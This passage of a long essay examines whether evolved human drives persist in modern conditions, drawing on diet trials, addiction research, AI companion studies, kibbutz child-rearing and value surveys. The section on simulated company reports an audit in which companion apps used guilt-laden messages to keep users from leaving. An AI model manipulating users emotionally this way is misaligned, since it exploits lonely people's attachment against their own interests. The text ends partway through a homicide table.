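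The dead are a better example, because everyone agrees that they existed and had wishes. A Roman who learned that his descendants would sell the family tomb and forget his name might well have thought them monstrous. Neglecting him narrows moral concern only if the dead still have interests, which philosophers dispute. Prisoners are a clearer example because they are alive and can suffer.

Gwern is right that moral concern hasn't expanded steadily in every direction, and the neglect of graves is one example. But the legal abolition of slavery, which had existed on every inhabited continent except perhaps Australia, is still an enormous change.

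### A drive that spreads or a rule that corrects it

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy is a poor guide to helping people. He compares it to a spotlight that picks out one attractive victim and leaves a million others in the dark. He thinks people do more good when they combine general compassion with reasoning about costs and numbers. If he is right, concern for distant people and animals would be largely a cultural achievement that works against empathy's bias.

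An old drive responding to new cues seems to explain only part of why concern has widened. That drive alone would lead people to protect animals that look and sound like babies and neglect the rest. Much of the evidence fits this pattern. Americans in the study by Crimston and colleagues cared more about highly sentient animals than about less sentient ones, and chickens in closed sheds get little help. But the same people placed the natural environment above the less sentient animals, although a coral reef can't show distress. Laws protecting lobsters and taxes that pay for vaccines abroad are also hard to explain by cues alone.

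Reasoning alone doesn't explain this concern either. An argument that pigs suffer as much as dogs won't persuade someone who doesn't care about dogs. Opponents of the slave trade had strong arguments, but they also printed pictures, and the medallion showed a kneeling man asking to be recognized as a brother. Charles Darwin described both processes in 1871, in a passage quoted in *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond*. He thought that concern for animals arose incidentally as human sympathies grew more tender, and then spread "through instruction and example to the young".

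The best explanation is probably that the inherited drive makes people care about suffering they notice, and that culture affects what they notice and what they do when they don't notice any. Laws and standing donations matter because they keep working when nobody feels sympathetic. A monthly payment for malaria nets goes through whether or not the donor is thinking about malaria. The drive's bias remains, and people can quickly return to it when they are frightened.

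The objects of empathy have changed, whereas parents still care for their children, though they spend more on them than parents once did. A person who gives a tenth of her income to strangers abroad is helping people a forager would never have heard of, or might have feared. She gains no obvious genetic advantage. Donors may win some admiration, but many give anonymously, and the money could have helped their own relatives.

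Few people who think carefully about this widening of concern want to reverse it. Someone who learns that her horror at slavery grew out of a response to crying infants is unlikely to conclude that the horror is a mistake. She is judging by her present values, and a slave-owner in ancient Athens would have judged differently. Her approval can't prove that wider concern is morally better, but it distinguishes her concern for strangers from a craving she would prefer not to have.

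## Appetites that persist but now do harm

Unwanted cravings often come from drives that have hardly changed. Someone who eats a whole packet of biscuits and regrets it has the same liking for sugar and fat that helped his ancestors through lean months. This appetite is robust both as a motive and in behaviour, but it evolved when foods like biscuits were not readily available.

### Giant eggs and striped rods

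In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied which features of an object make an animal respond to it. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot near the tip of its parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. Tinbergen and his students held model heads and other objects in front of newly hatched chicks and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with three white bands near the tip got more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also gave oystercatchers, a type of wading bird, a choice between their own eggs and a giant artificial one. They tried to sit on the giant egg, though it was far too big to incubate.

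The rod and the giant egg are both supernormal stimuli. Animals probably respond to them because selection can shape responses only to things animals meet. If larger eggs tend to produce healthier chicks, birds that prefer larger eggs will do better. The preference needs no upper limit, because no natural egg is anywhere near as large as Tinbergen's.

Some animals benefit from this weakness in others. Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble found in 1998 that a single cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood, and the warblers bring it about as much food as they would bring four of their own chicks.

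People make supernormal stimuli for one another, often on purpose. Steven Byrnes's essay *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* lists ice cream and video games among the new options that human inventiveness has created. A snack company can make a supernormal stimulus without a theory of people's tastes, by trying dozens of recipes and keeping the one that sells best.

### Sugar, fat, salt and fullness

Babies relax their faces when they taste sugar within hours of birth, before they have had much chance to learn what it is. In the wild, sweetness usually means ripe fruit or honey, and Hadza foragers rank honey as their favourite food. Cats, which live on meat, can't taste sugar because one of their genes for the sweet receptor no longer works. Fat has more than twice as many calories per gram as sugar. Salt is essential and was often hard to find far from the sea.

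A forager could safely eat as much sugar and fat as he could get, because getting them meant climbing to a bees' nest or running down an antelope. Doughnuts and crisps are rich in both fat and carbohydrate, a combination found in few wild foods. In a 2018 experiment by Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues, people bid more for snacks that combined the two than for snacks with mainly one, even when the calories were the same and they liked the snacks equally.

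Food tastes good immediately, but fullness takes several minutes because the stomach has to stretch and the gut has to release hormones. A person can swallow a lot of soft food in that time. Over months, body fat also regulates hunger through a hormone called leptin. When people lose fat, their leptin falls and they get hungrier, but when they gain fat, the extra leptin does little to reduce their appetite. This imbalance would have suited people who were more likely to starve than to become obese.

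### Two diets on a hospital ward

In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health tested whether industrially made food causes people to overeat. Twenty adults, half of them women, lived on a research ward for four weeks. In random order, they spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives, and two weeks on unprocessed food. The two menus offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much or as little as they liked. According to *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a reanalysis of the data, the researchers served each person twice the energy they needed and weighed what was left.

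Participants ate 508 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet than on a comparison diet. *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed. Participants gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the comparison diet.

Participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant, according to *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, so the processed food may not have been a supernormal stimulus. Instead, people may have eaten too much of it before they felt full. They ate the processed meals faster, and the solid processed food had many more calories per gram. The two diets matched on this measure only when drinks were included. However, the same reanalysis found that people do respond to calories in energy-rich meals.

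The trial followed only twenty people for four weeks, and *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* warns against using it to predict weight over many years. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* reports a smaller effect from a longer English trial. That trial gave 55 overweight adults each kind of food for eight weeks, and both menus followed official dietary advice. Participants lost 2.1% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.1% on ultra-processed food. They had previously been getting at least half their calories from ultra-processed food, and they lost weight even on a better selection of it. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* notes that none of the main feeding trials has kept people on a diet for more than eight weeks.

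### Obesity and exercise around the world

The World Health Organization estimates that 890 million adults were obese in 2022. That was 16% of all adults, more than double the 1990 rate. In 2025 UNICEF reported that, for the first time, more of the world's school-age children and teenagers were obese than underweight.

Many people blame obesity on desk jobs and cars. McGrosky, Luke and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation in *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum*, using data from 4,213 adults in 34 populations, from Hadza foragers to Norwegians. The adults had drunk water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only in water, but some of the oxygen also leaves as carbon dioxide. The difference between the rates at which the two leave shows how much carbon dioxide a person breathes out, and so how many calories they burn.

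People in rich countries burned more calories in total because they had bigger bodies. After adjusting for body size, total expenditure was about 6% lower in the most developed populations than in the least developed, and most of the difference was in the energy bodies use at rest. Energy spent on physical activity did not decline significantly. For their size, the Hadza burned about as much as the Americans and Norwegians in the study.

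Men in the richest countries had 12.5 percentage points more body fat than forager men. Among men, a drop in energy expenditure as large as the biggest gap between economic groups was associated with roughly one percentage point more body fat, so lower expenditure could explain only about a tenth of the extra fat. McGrosky and colleagues attribute most of the rest to eating more. In the 25 populations with dietary data, people also had more body fat where ultra-processed food made up more of the diet. Meat consumption showed no such link once the analysis took ultra-processed food into account.

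The team inferred how much most of these people ate rather than measuring it directly, since people whose weight is steady must take in about as much energy as they burn. Comparing populations at one time also can't prove that processed food caused the difference, though Hall's trial makes it more plausible. Some of the extra food did people good, since those in richer countries were taller and had more muscle and other lean tissue.

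### Drugs, gambling and pornography

Addictive drugs can bypass the cues that normally trigger reward. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their brains. Nicotine, cocaine and opioids act chemically on some of the same circuits, so a smoker gets the reward without having found food or pleased anyone.

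The evidence of harm is overwhelming for tobacco and very strong for alcohol and opioids. Tobacco alone kills more than seven million people a year, according to the WHO. But most people who try drugs don't become addicted. The United Nations estimated that 292 million people used drugs other than alcohol and tobacco in 2022, and 64 million had a drug use disorder.

Gambling relies on unpredictable rewards, which can keep an animal trying for longer than regular ones, as B. F. Skinner found with pigeons. This persistence would have helped foragers, since a hunter who gave up after three bad days would have gone hungry. A slot machine also pays out unpredictably, but its owner has set the odds so that persistent players lose. In 2021, Naomi Muggleton and colleagues used the records of millions of British bank customers and found that heavier gamblers missed more loan payments and were more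 likely to die during the study. These are correlations, and desperate people may gamble more. Better evidence comes from the United States, where Brett Hollenbeck and colleagues found that bankruptcies rose after states legalised online sports betting. The financial harm to a minority of heavy gamblers is well established, though betting a few pounds on a horse race once a year probably has no effect.

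Sexual images can arouse people without a partner present. Monkeys seek out such images too. In a 2005 experiment, thirsty male macaques gave up some of their fruit juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters. The evidence that pornography harms its users is much weaker than the evidence for gambling. The WHO recognises compulsive sexual behaviour as a disorder, and some people with it spend hours a day on pornography and can't stop. But the psychologist Joshua Grubbs and colleagues have found that whether people believe they are addicted depends heavily on whether they think pornography is wrong, as well as on how much they watch. Samuel Perry and Cyrus Schleifer found that married Americans who started using pornography were about twice as likely to divorce by the next survey, but an unhappy marriage could easily lead to both.

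### Simulated company

Chatbots can now supply some of the cues of friendship. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

This doesn't show that AI companions make people lonely. A lonely girl may turn to a chatbot because she has nobody else to talk to, or something else may cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. For example, if her family moves to a new city, she may lose her friends and spend more time on her phone. Gallup questioned people only once, and its researchers say they can't determine which causes which.

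Studies that follow people over time help a little in telling whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or the reverse. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults for a year. More social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Those who stayed heavily involved with chatbots spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. Time spent with others was measured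 only in that survey, so withdrawing from people could have led to the heavy use.

Experiments can settle the direction of causation, but so far they have mostly not tested artificial friends. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a randomly assigned period of two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. But 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the study is better evidence about AI replacing small everyday conversations than about artificial friends.

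*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games for three weeks, and found no significant overall effect on their social lives. In another trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who used a chatbot more each day became more emotionally dependent on it over four weeks. But participants largely decided how long to chat, and the trial had no group without a chatbot.

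*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that AI companion apps trigger attachment especially strongly because they are always available, seem to understand and never judge. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. Experiments suggest that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieves loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger does, but the relief doesn't build up from day to day.

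Companion apps can also trigger the drive to give care. De Freitas cites an audit of five major apps, all of which used emotional pressure when people tried to leave. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who feels guilty about closing the app is responding to simulated distress, much as a parent responds to a real cry.

For most young people, though, an AI companion is unlikely to be a supernormal stimulus. Around 93% of those in the Gallup study had at least one strong in-person friendship, and they generally described those friendships as their strongest. In most countries, users were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment in which first-year students got more relief from texting another student than from texting a supportive chatbot. The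 researchers suggest that the students benefited from giving support as well as receiving it. The isolated users De Freitas has in mind may respond differently, and nobody has yet followed people who grew up with these apps.

### Paying to want less

People have long had ways of acting against their own drives. Some keep biscuits out of the house, and some gamblers ask casinos to ban them. These methods work by avoiding what triggers the appetite, while a new class of drugs weakens the appetite itself.

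After a meal, the gut releases the hormone GLP-1, which slows the emptying of the stomach and acts on the brain to reduce hunger. The body breaks the hormone down within minutes. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1 but lasts about a week, so it signals fullness for much longer than any meal does. John Blundell and colleagues gave semaglutide to 30 people with obesity for 12 weeks. When they could eat as much as they wanted, they ate 24% fewer calories than when they took a placebo, and they had fewer cravings.

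In the main trial of semaglutide for weight loss, published in 2021, 1,961 adults received weekly injections of the drug or a placebo for 68 weeks, along with advice on diet and exercise. Those on the drug lost an average of 14.9% of their weight, compared with 2.4% on the placebo. In a direct comparison published in 2025, people on tirzepatide, which also imitates a second gut hormone, lost an average of 20.2%, compared with 13.7% on semaglutide. In a trial of 17,604 people with heart disease, semaglutide cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20%, from 8.0% of patients to 6.5%.

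Drugs such as semaglutide often cause nausea, and they suppress appetite only while people take them. Within a year of stopping semaglutide, people regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

In a November 2025 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 12% of American adults said they were taking a GLP-1 drug, for weight loss or for a condition such as diabetes. In Gallup's surveys, the share of American adults with obesity fell from a peak of 39.9% in 2022 to 37.0% in 2025. The drugs plausibly explain part of that fall, but it can't be proved from surveys.

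Millions of people now pay for semaglutide to take away some of their enjoyment of good food, though Soares wrote that people would fight anyone who tried to do that. Hardly anyone takes the drug to have more descendants, so taking it doesn't make them fitness maximisers. They want to avoid a heart attack, look better or keep up with their children, and those wishes also come at least partly from evolved drives.

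### Ill health, lost fitness and regret

Overeating can damage people's health, reduce their genetic fitness and conflict with what they want on reflection. Each of these can happen without the others.

Harms to health, evolutionary fitness and well-being do not always occur together. Developing diabetes at 65 after decades of sugary food seriously harms a woman's health but probably changes her fitness very little, because her children are already adults, though she may be less able to help with her grandchildren. A couple who use contraception and have no children lose a great deal of fitness but may be healthy and delighted with their lives. A man who spends every evening at a betting terminal may have three children and a healthy heart, and still hate what he is doing.

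The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this last kind of conflict in 1971. People have desires about their own desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug and wishes he didn't, while a willing addict has the same craving and is content with it. An outsider who measured only their health or number of children couldn't tell them apart.

People can misjudge their own drives even on reflection. Someone with anorexia may sincerely want to eat less when she is dangerously thin, and a man may be ashamed of a harmless habit because his neighbours disapprove of it. Still, what people do about their drives is a fair guide to which failures matter to them. They buy nicotine patches and appetite suppressants to protect their health or to stop doing something they regret. Those who buy fertility treatment do so because they want a child, and they generally stop once they have the family they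 hoped for.

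## Attempts to abolish family ties and rank

Some communities and governments have tried to weaken family ties or abolish rank for everyone. These attempts are a harder test of a drive than new technology is. Technology such as the supermarket leaves parents free to love their children as before, but the founders of Israel's kibbutzim planned daily life so that parents would matter less.

Such experiments can end for reasons other than human nature, such as lack of money, quarrels over leadership or the loss of members to better jobs. The evidence for a resilient drive is strongest when people who grew up under the new rules press to end them while the community is still doing well, even to their own disadvantage.

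### The kibbutz children's houses

A kibbutz is a self-governing village, typically of 400 to 900 people, whose members traditionally owned everything in common. Most of the founders were young socialist Jews from Eastern Europe. *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) reports that the founders chose to raise children collectively to free women from child care, end fathers' absolute authority and bring up people who would think of the group first. They also wanted to keep the children safe. In the early settlements, children slept in the only brick building and never went hungry, while the adults lived in tents on rationed food.

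Children ate, washed and slept in the children's houses. They visited home each day, and afterwards their parents brought them back and put them to bed. At night, two women on a weekly rota watched over every child under 12, using intercoms and making rounds. In the early decades, trained caregivers had the final say over children's upbringing and restricted parents' visits. Aviezer and colleagues cite a survey of 183 societies, none of which had infants sleep away from their parents.

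*Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) measured the effect of these nights apart by comparing 23 infants who slept in communal houses with 25 from kibbutzim where infants slept at home. Infants in both groups were 14 to 22 months old and spent about nine hours a day, six days a week, in an infants' house. In the test, the mother left her child twice, for three minutes each time, and came back. A securely attached child may be upset when she leaves but calms down when she returns. An ambivalent child both seeks and resists contact with her.

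Of the infants who slept at home, 80% were securely attached, compared with 48% of those who slept communally. Adding a newer category for disorganised behaviour lowered the figures to 60% and 26%. The people who scored the tests didn't know where each child slept, and the two groups were alike in temperament, daytime care and play with their mothers. However, the researchers couldn't assign families to kibbutzim, and the percentages are imprecise because the study included so few infants. Sagi and colleagues suggest that a mother who responds all day but can't be reached at night seems unpredictable to a baby.

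Insecurely attached infants are still attached to their mothers. In the original scoring, nearly all the insecure infants were ambivalent, and none avoided their mothers. These children still wanted their mothers after months of sleeping in a communal house and spending long days with professional caregivers. Communal sleeping seems to have made the bond less secure without replacing it.

This probably did little lasting harm. *A century of childhood, parenting, and family life in the kibbutz* concludes that objective studies found negligible differences between children raised on a kibbutz and others, although some research reviewed by Aviezer and colleagues found that adults raised there were less able to form intimate friendships. So visible damage to children probably wasn't the main reason parents turned against the system.

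### Why the children went home

In the 1950s, some kibbutz members had doubts about children's communal sleeping. In the early 1960s, kibbutzim introduced a daily visit for mothers, which people jokingly called the "love hour". A 1975 survey of six kibbutzim found that 55% of young women born on a kibbutz wanted children to sleep at home, while 27% preferred the children's houses. By the early 1990s, only 3 of about 260 kibbutzim still had communal sleeping. The last was Baram, where the children moved home in 1997.

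Women led the campaign. In *Women in the Kibbutz* (1975), the anthropologist Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher, whose marriage records started the debate about sexual aversion among kibbutz peers, argued that evolution had given women a stronger disposition towards maternal and domestic life. They argued that the founders had freed women from traditional roles and that women had chosen to return to them. According to Kirkus Reviews, they had statistics on 34,040 members.

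In *Gender Equality* (1989), the sociologist Judith Buber Agassi disputes this history. She points out that men had never done their share of child care, so the kibbutz never tested whether equal roles would last. Many women spent their working lives looking after other people's children or doing laundry, and frustration with those jobs may have made home life more attractive. Moving children home also required a general meeting's approval, and men usually outnumbered women there and spoke more.

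These are good objections to the claim that women have a special domestic instinct, but weaker ones to the claim that parents want their children near them. If many men also voted for the change, both sexes probably shared that desire. A later study of 40 fathers, *The effect of children's sleeping arrangements (Communal vs. Familial) on fatherhood*, found that those whose children slept at home were more involved with them and more satisfied with fatherhood. Only seven of the men preferred communal sleeping, and all seven were over 50.

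Frustration at work can't be the whole explanation either, because women who looked after toddlers all day asked to look after their own at night as well. If they were only tired of the work, they might have asked for a different job. Kibbutzim also took on heavy debts to enlarge family homes, even during the economic troubles of the 1980s.

Those troubles don't explain why the children moved home. In *Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism*, Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2025) found that the kibbutzim hit hardest by the mid-1980s debt crisis had been no more likely than others to end communal sleeping before the crisis. Kibbutz Baram was prosperous, with a successful plastics factory, and Cockburn (1997) reported in *End of the kibbutz dream* that it still paid everyone equally when its children moved home. Its economic manager said the main reason for the change was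 "pressure from the mothers", and that the children had wanted to stay.

Outside norms are a more serious rival explanation. Kibbutz members served in the army with other Israelis and read the same psychologists, who by the 1950s were warning about separating infants from their mothers. One member of Baram told The Independent that "people don't like to be different from others." Pressure to conform probably explains why the last few kibbutzim ended communal sleeping, but not why so many had already ended it while still rejecting private property and wages, which were just as normal in the rest of Israel.

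*Balancing the family and the collective in raising children* (Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn, 2002) argues that communal sleeping was bound to end because it went against what most parents and children needed. "Bound to" is too strong, since the system lasted about seventy years. The founders may also have accepted communal sleeping partly out of parental concern, because a brick building was safer for a baby than a tent. Once families had solid houses and enough to eat, the same concern was a reason to bring children home. The kibbutz is still the best evidence in this section that parents' attachment to their children can survive an organised attempt to reduce it.

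### The retreat from equal pay

Kibbutz members received no wages. Each got an equal share of the kibbutz's income, regardless of skill or effort, and anyone with an outside job handed over the salary. According to Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, members worked longer hours than other Israelis, even though they had little financial incentive to work hard. Nobody would sit next to a lazy member in the dining hall.

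People therefore still had plenty of reasons to care about their standing under equal pay. The kibbutz stopped rewarding prestige with money, but prestige and some material privileges remained. Agassi notes that men, who held most of the senior posts, had easier access to cars, flats in town and trips abroad, while child care and laundry had low prestige.

From the 1970s kibbutzim borrowed heavily, mostly for housing and other facilities, while high inflation made loans easy to repay. When the government introduced a programme to stop inflation in 1985, interest rates rose and many kibbutzim couldn't repay their debts. In the 1990s farm prices fell, and skilled members could earn far more elsewhere because of a technology boom. *The Limits of Equality* reports that productive members were the most likely to leave, and that wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer people and stayed more equal. Starting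 in the late 1990s, most kibbutzim let members keep much of what they earned. By 2004 only about 15% still shared everything equally.

The crisis made members of the worst-hit kibbutzim more supportive of paying people different wages, and the change lasted for over twenty years, according to surveys analysed by Abramitzky and colleagues. After a kibbutz introduced market wages, its members' support for economic equality fell further, but their support for a safety net grew. The reformed kibbutzim tax wages to guarantee an income for older members and the lowest earners.

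This is weak evidence for a drive for status. An engineer with no interest in outranking her neighbours might still leave for a salary that would buy her children a bigger house. Equal sharing lasted for most of a century and broke down under debt and competition from outside employers. The retreat from equal sharing mainly shows how hard it is to keep productive people in an equal community when they are free to leave.

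### Oneida's war on "special love"

The preacher John Humphrey Noyes founded a Christian commune at Oneida, New York, in 1848, which grew to about 300 people. Noyes taught that exclusive love for a spouse or for one's own child was selfish. Under his system of "complex marriage", every man was married to every woman, and the community separated couples who became too attached.

Children moved into a separate wing when they were toddlers and saw their parents on visits. The community could suspend those visits if a mother and child seemed too close. Around 1851 the girls had to burn their dolls in a stove, because members thought dolls encouraged the wrong kind of motherly feeling. Noyes's son Pierrepont recalled in *My Father's House* (1937) that he visited his mother once or twice a week. She lavished affection on him to make up for their time apart, while he half wished she would let him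 play with the toys she kept for him.

In 1879 Noyes fled to Canada to avoid arrest after local clergymen campaigned against the community's sexual practices. Members gave up complex marriage that August, and more than 70 married within a year. At the start of 1881 they turned the commune into a company, and children went to live with their parents.

The threat of prosecution and a dispute over who should succeed Noyes did much to end the experiment, so its collapse is weak evidence about human nature. Members' behaviour before and after the collapse is more useful. For three decades, the community had to keep watching for attachments that its members had sincerely promised to avoid. Some members who wanted ordinary marriages had grown up at Oneida, but they also knew how other Americans lived, and a woman with children had good reason to fear the stigma of being unmarried. The case is evidence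 of a resilient drive, though weaker evidence than the kibbutz provides.

### Soviet family law

Many Bolsheviks expected the family to wither away once public canteens, laundries and nurseries had taken over its work. The family code of 1918 recognised only civil marriage, let either spouse end it on request and gave children the same rights whether or not their parents had married. It also banned adoption, partly because lawmakers thought the state would bring up orphans better. A second code, passed in 1926, gave unregistered couples many of the rights of married ones and let one spouse get a divorce without the other being present. The registry office then notified the absent spouse by post.

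The Soviet state never built enough nurseries and canteens to replace the family. War and famine had left millions of children homeless, and state orphanages couldn't feed them all, so the government made adoption legal again in 1926 and paid peasant households to take children in. Moscow had roughly one divorce for every two marriages that year. Many mothers went to court for child support from men who had left them. Peasants objected to the new family code because a whole household might have to give up a cow to support one son's child.

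In 1936 Stalin's government banned most abortions, made divorce expensive, increased the penalties for not paying child support and offered payments to mothers of large families. It wanted more births and more stable households. During the public discussion before the ban, many women wrote letters opposing it, often because they had no room for another child. Births rose briefly and then fell again.

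The government changed the law for its own purposes, and nobody could vote it out, so this reversal doesn't show that family feeling defeated ideology. Families were useful to the state because they raised children far more cheaply than orphanages did. In the 1920s, many fathers left their children once the law made leaving easy, which is some evidence against a robust drive in fathers. Mothers mostly kept theirs, but the law had never tried to take children away from them.

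### Armies without ranks

In December 1917 the Bolsheviks abolished all military ranks and titles, officers' shoulder boards, and saluting outside duty. They also let soldiers elect their commanders. Leon Trotsky ended the elections within months because he needed experienced officers to fight a civil war. Soldiers in the new Red Army addressed a superior by his job, such as "comrade battalion commander". Personal ranks returned in 1935 and the rank of general in 1940. In 1943 the army brought back shoulder boards, which revolutionaries had torn off the uniforms of the Tsar's officers.

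China's army introduced formal ranks in 1955, abolished them in 1965 in the name of equality between officers and men, and restored them in 1988. In the years without ranks, everyone wore the same plain uniform with a red star on the cap, except that officers' jackets had four pockets and ordinary soldiers' had two, so people could still tell them apart. Officers also kept their posts and pay grades.

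Neither army abolished hierarchy for long, if at all. They mainly removed titles and badges, and both had practical reasons to restore them. If a commander dies in battle, soldiers from different units need to know at once who takes over, and Chinese reformers blamed the lack of ranks for confusion in the 1979 war with Vietnam. Even soldiers who cared nothing for status would need to know whose orders to follow. These cases therefore show that ranks are useful to a large modern army, but provide hardly any evidence about what soldiers want. Ranks may not be as useful in other kinds of army, since China's Communists had won a civil war without formal ones.

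### Celibate orders

Monks and nuns are the best counterexample to the idea that family ties always return. Buddhist monasteries have existed for well over two thousand years, and Benedictine ones for about fifteen hundred. Their members give up marriage, children and private property for life. The sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict forbids monks to accept letters or small gifts from their parents without the abbot's permission.

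A monastery recruits from families outside, whereas a kibbutz has to suit the children born in it. In modern times, most recruits are adults who have chosen the monastic life, and those who find it unbearable can usually leave. An order can therefore last for centuries even if celibacy suits only one person in a thousand. The Shakers, a celibate Protestant sect that grew to several thousand members in nineteenth-century America, also depended on recruitment. They took in many orphans and raised them communally, but most left when they grew up, and only a handful of Shakers remain.

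Religious orders also redirect family feelings towards fellow members, who call one another brother, sister, father and mother. The anthropologist Hector Qirko has argued that such institutions keep people committed by imitating the cues of kinship, such as shared living, similar clothes and family terms for unrelated people, and by keeping recruits away from their real relatives. This is plausible, though religious belief and a secure place to live also give people reasons to stay.

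Celibate orders show that some people can resist the desire for children of their own and still be content. But the orders depend on other people having children, so they aren't evidence that a whole society could do the same.

Benedict was more cautious about rank. He told monks to ignore differences of birth and wealth, but he still ranked each of them, mainly by when they had joined. A monk who arrived at the second hour of the day ranked below one who had arrived at the first, whatever their ages.

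## Values that did change with industrialisation

Parents in many rich countries are still devoted to their children, but fewer now want them to be obedient. Over several centuries Europeans largely stopped killing each other over insults, and in recent decades many people have come to accept divorce and homosexuality. An account of lasting motivations that omits these changes will make human values look more stable than they are.

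### Obedience, religion and sexual norms

The World Values Survey has asked adults around the world about their values in seven rounds since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed how 406,185 people in 76 countries answered 40 questions that appeared in every round. They scaled the answers from 0 to 1, averaged them by country and measured how widely the averages were spread.

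Countries' answers moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first and last rounds, the spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 94% on prostitution, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Most of the change came in the first five rounds.

In their first surveys, similar shares of Australians (39%) and Pakistanis (32%) named obedience as an important quality in children. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. On a scale where 1 means divorce is fully justifiable, Australians' average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.74, while Pakistanis' rose only from 0.10 to 0.15.

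Getting richer doesn't change values in the same way everywhere. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. Meanwhile, the share of people who thought responsibility was an important quality in children rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong but fell slightly in Canada.

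Other researchers see a more general trend. *Cultures and Persons* describes Christian Welzel's finding that "emancipative" values, which put individual freedom above the demands of the group, rose in almost every country sampled and fastest in knowledge economies. *Emancipating Sexuality* reports that the rise continued in surveys from 2011 to 2014. But Jackson and Medvedev found that the averages for Asia and Africa changed little on the seven questions where countries diverged most.

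Religiosity has changed less consistently. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart found that 33 of 49 countries became more religious between 1981 and 2007, but 43 of the 49 then became less religious by about 2019. In some Middle Eastern countries, religiosity has risen along with wealth.

Many of these questions measure what people will tolerate in others. A Canadian who now thinks divorce is justifiable may be as attached to her husband as her grandmother was to hers. The changes matter a great deal, since governments have imprisoned people for homosexuality, but we can learn little from them about how strongly people love their children or want respect.

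### Friends, family and dog names

Santos, Varnum and Grossmann (2017), in *Global Increases in Individualism*, examined 51 years of data on individualist habits and values in 78 countries. Individualism rose in most of them. The Association for Psychological Science puts the worldwide increase since 1960 at roughly 12%. People increasingly valued friends relative to family, wanted independent children and supported free expression. The rise was correlated mainly with economic development, and less with changes in disease and natural disasters. In China, however, individualist values fell while the economy grew.

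The measure of individualism that compares the importance of friends with that of family can rise because friends have become more important, even if people care about family as much as before. In nearly every country in the World Values Survey, a large majority still call family "very important".

*Temporal Changes in Individualism and Their Ramification in Japan* lists rising divorce, shrinking households and a decline in common baby names as signs of rising individualism. Common dog names also became rarer in Japan between 2006 and 2014. Changes in attitudes are less clear. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an analysis of long-running surveys in Japan and the United States. In both countries, some answers became more individualist and others more collectivist. People may also live alone for reasons other than individualism, such as being able to afford it or having outlived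 a spouse.

### The ideal number of children

Industrialisation gave women more food and less physical work, which should have made it easier to have large families. Yet people came to want smaller ones, as *Impact of energy availability and physical activity on variation in fertility* notes. In Gallup polls, 77% of Americans in 1945 said the ideal family had three or more children. The figure was still 70% in 1967, but fell to 52% by 1971 and was 45% in 2023. In a 2012 survey in Niger, women's average ideal was about nine children.

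The American figure fell by 18 points in four years, which is too fast for a genetic change and probably too fast for a change in people's feelings for children. Stated ideals probably depend on what people think they can afford and on what their neighbours are doing. They have also fallen less than actual births, and few people in any country say that the ideal family has no children.

### Homicide in Europe since the Middle Ages

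Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, collected about 390 estimates of European homicide rates before national statistics began, from more than ninety publications. Historians had worked them out from coroners' rolls, court records and lists of banished men. With later national figures added, the averages are:

| Period | Homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
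| 13th–14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
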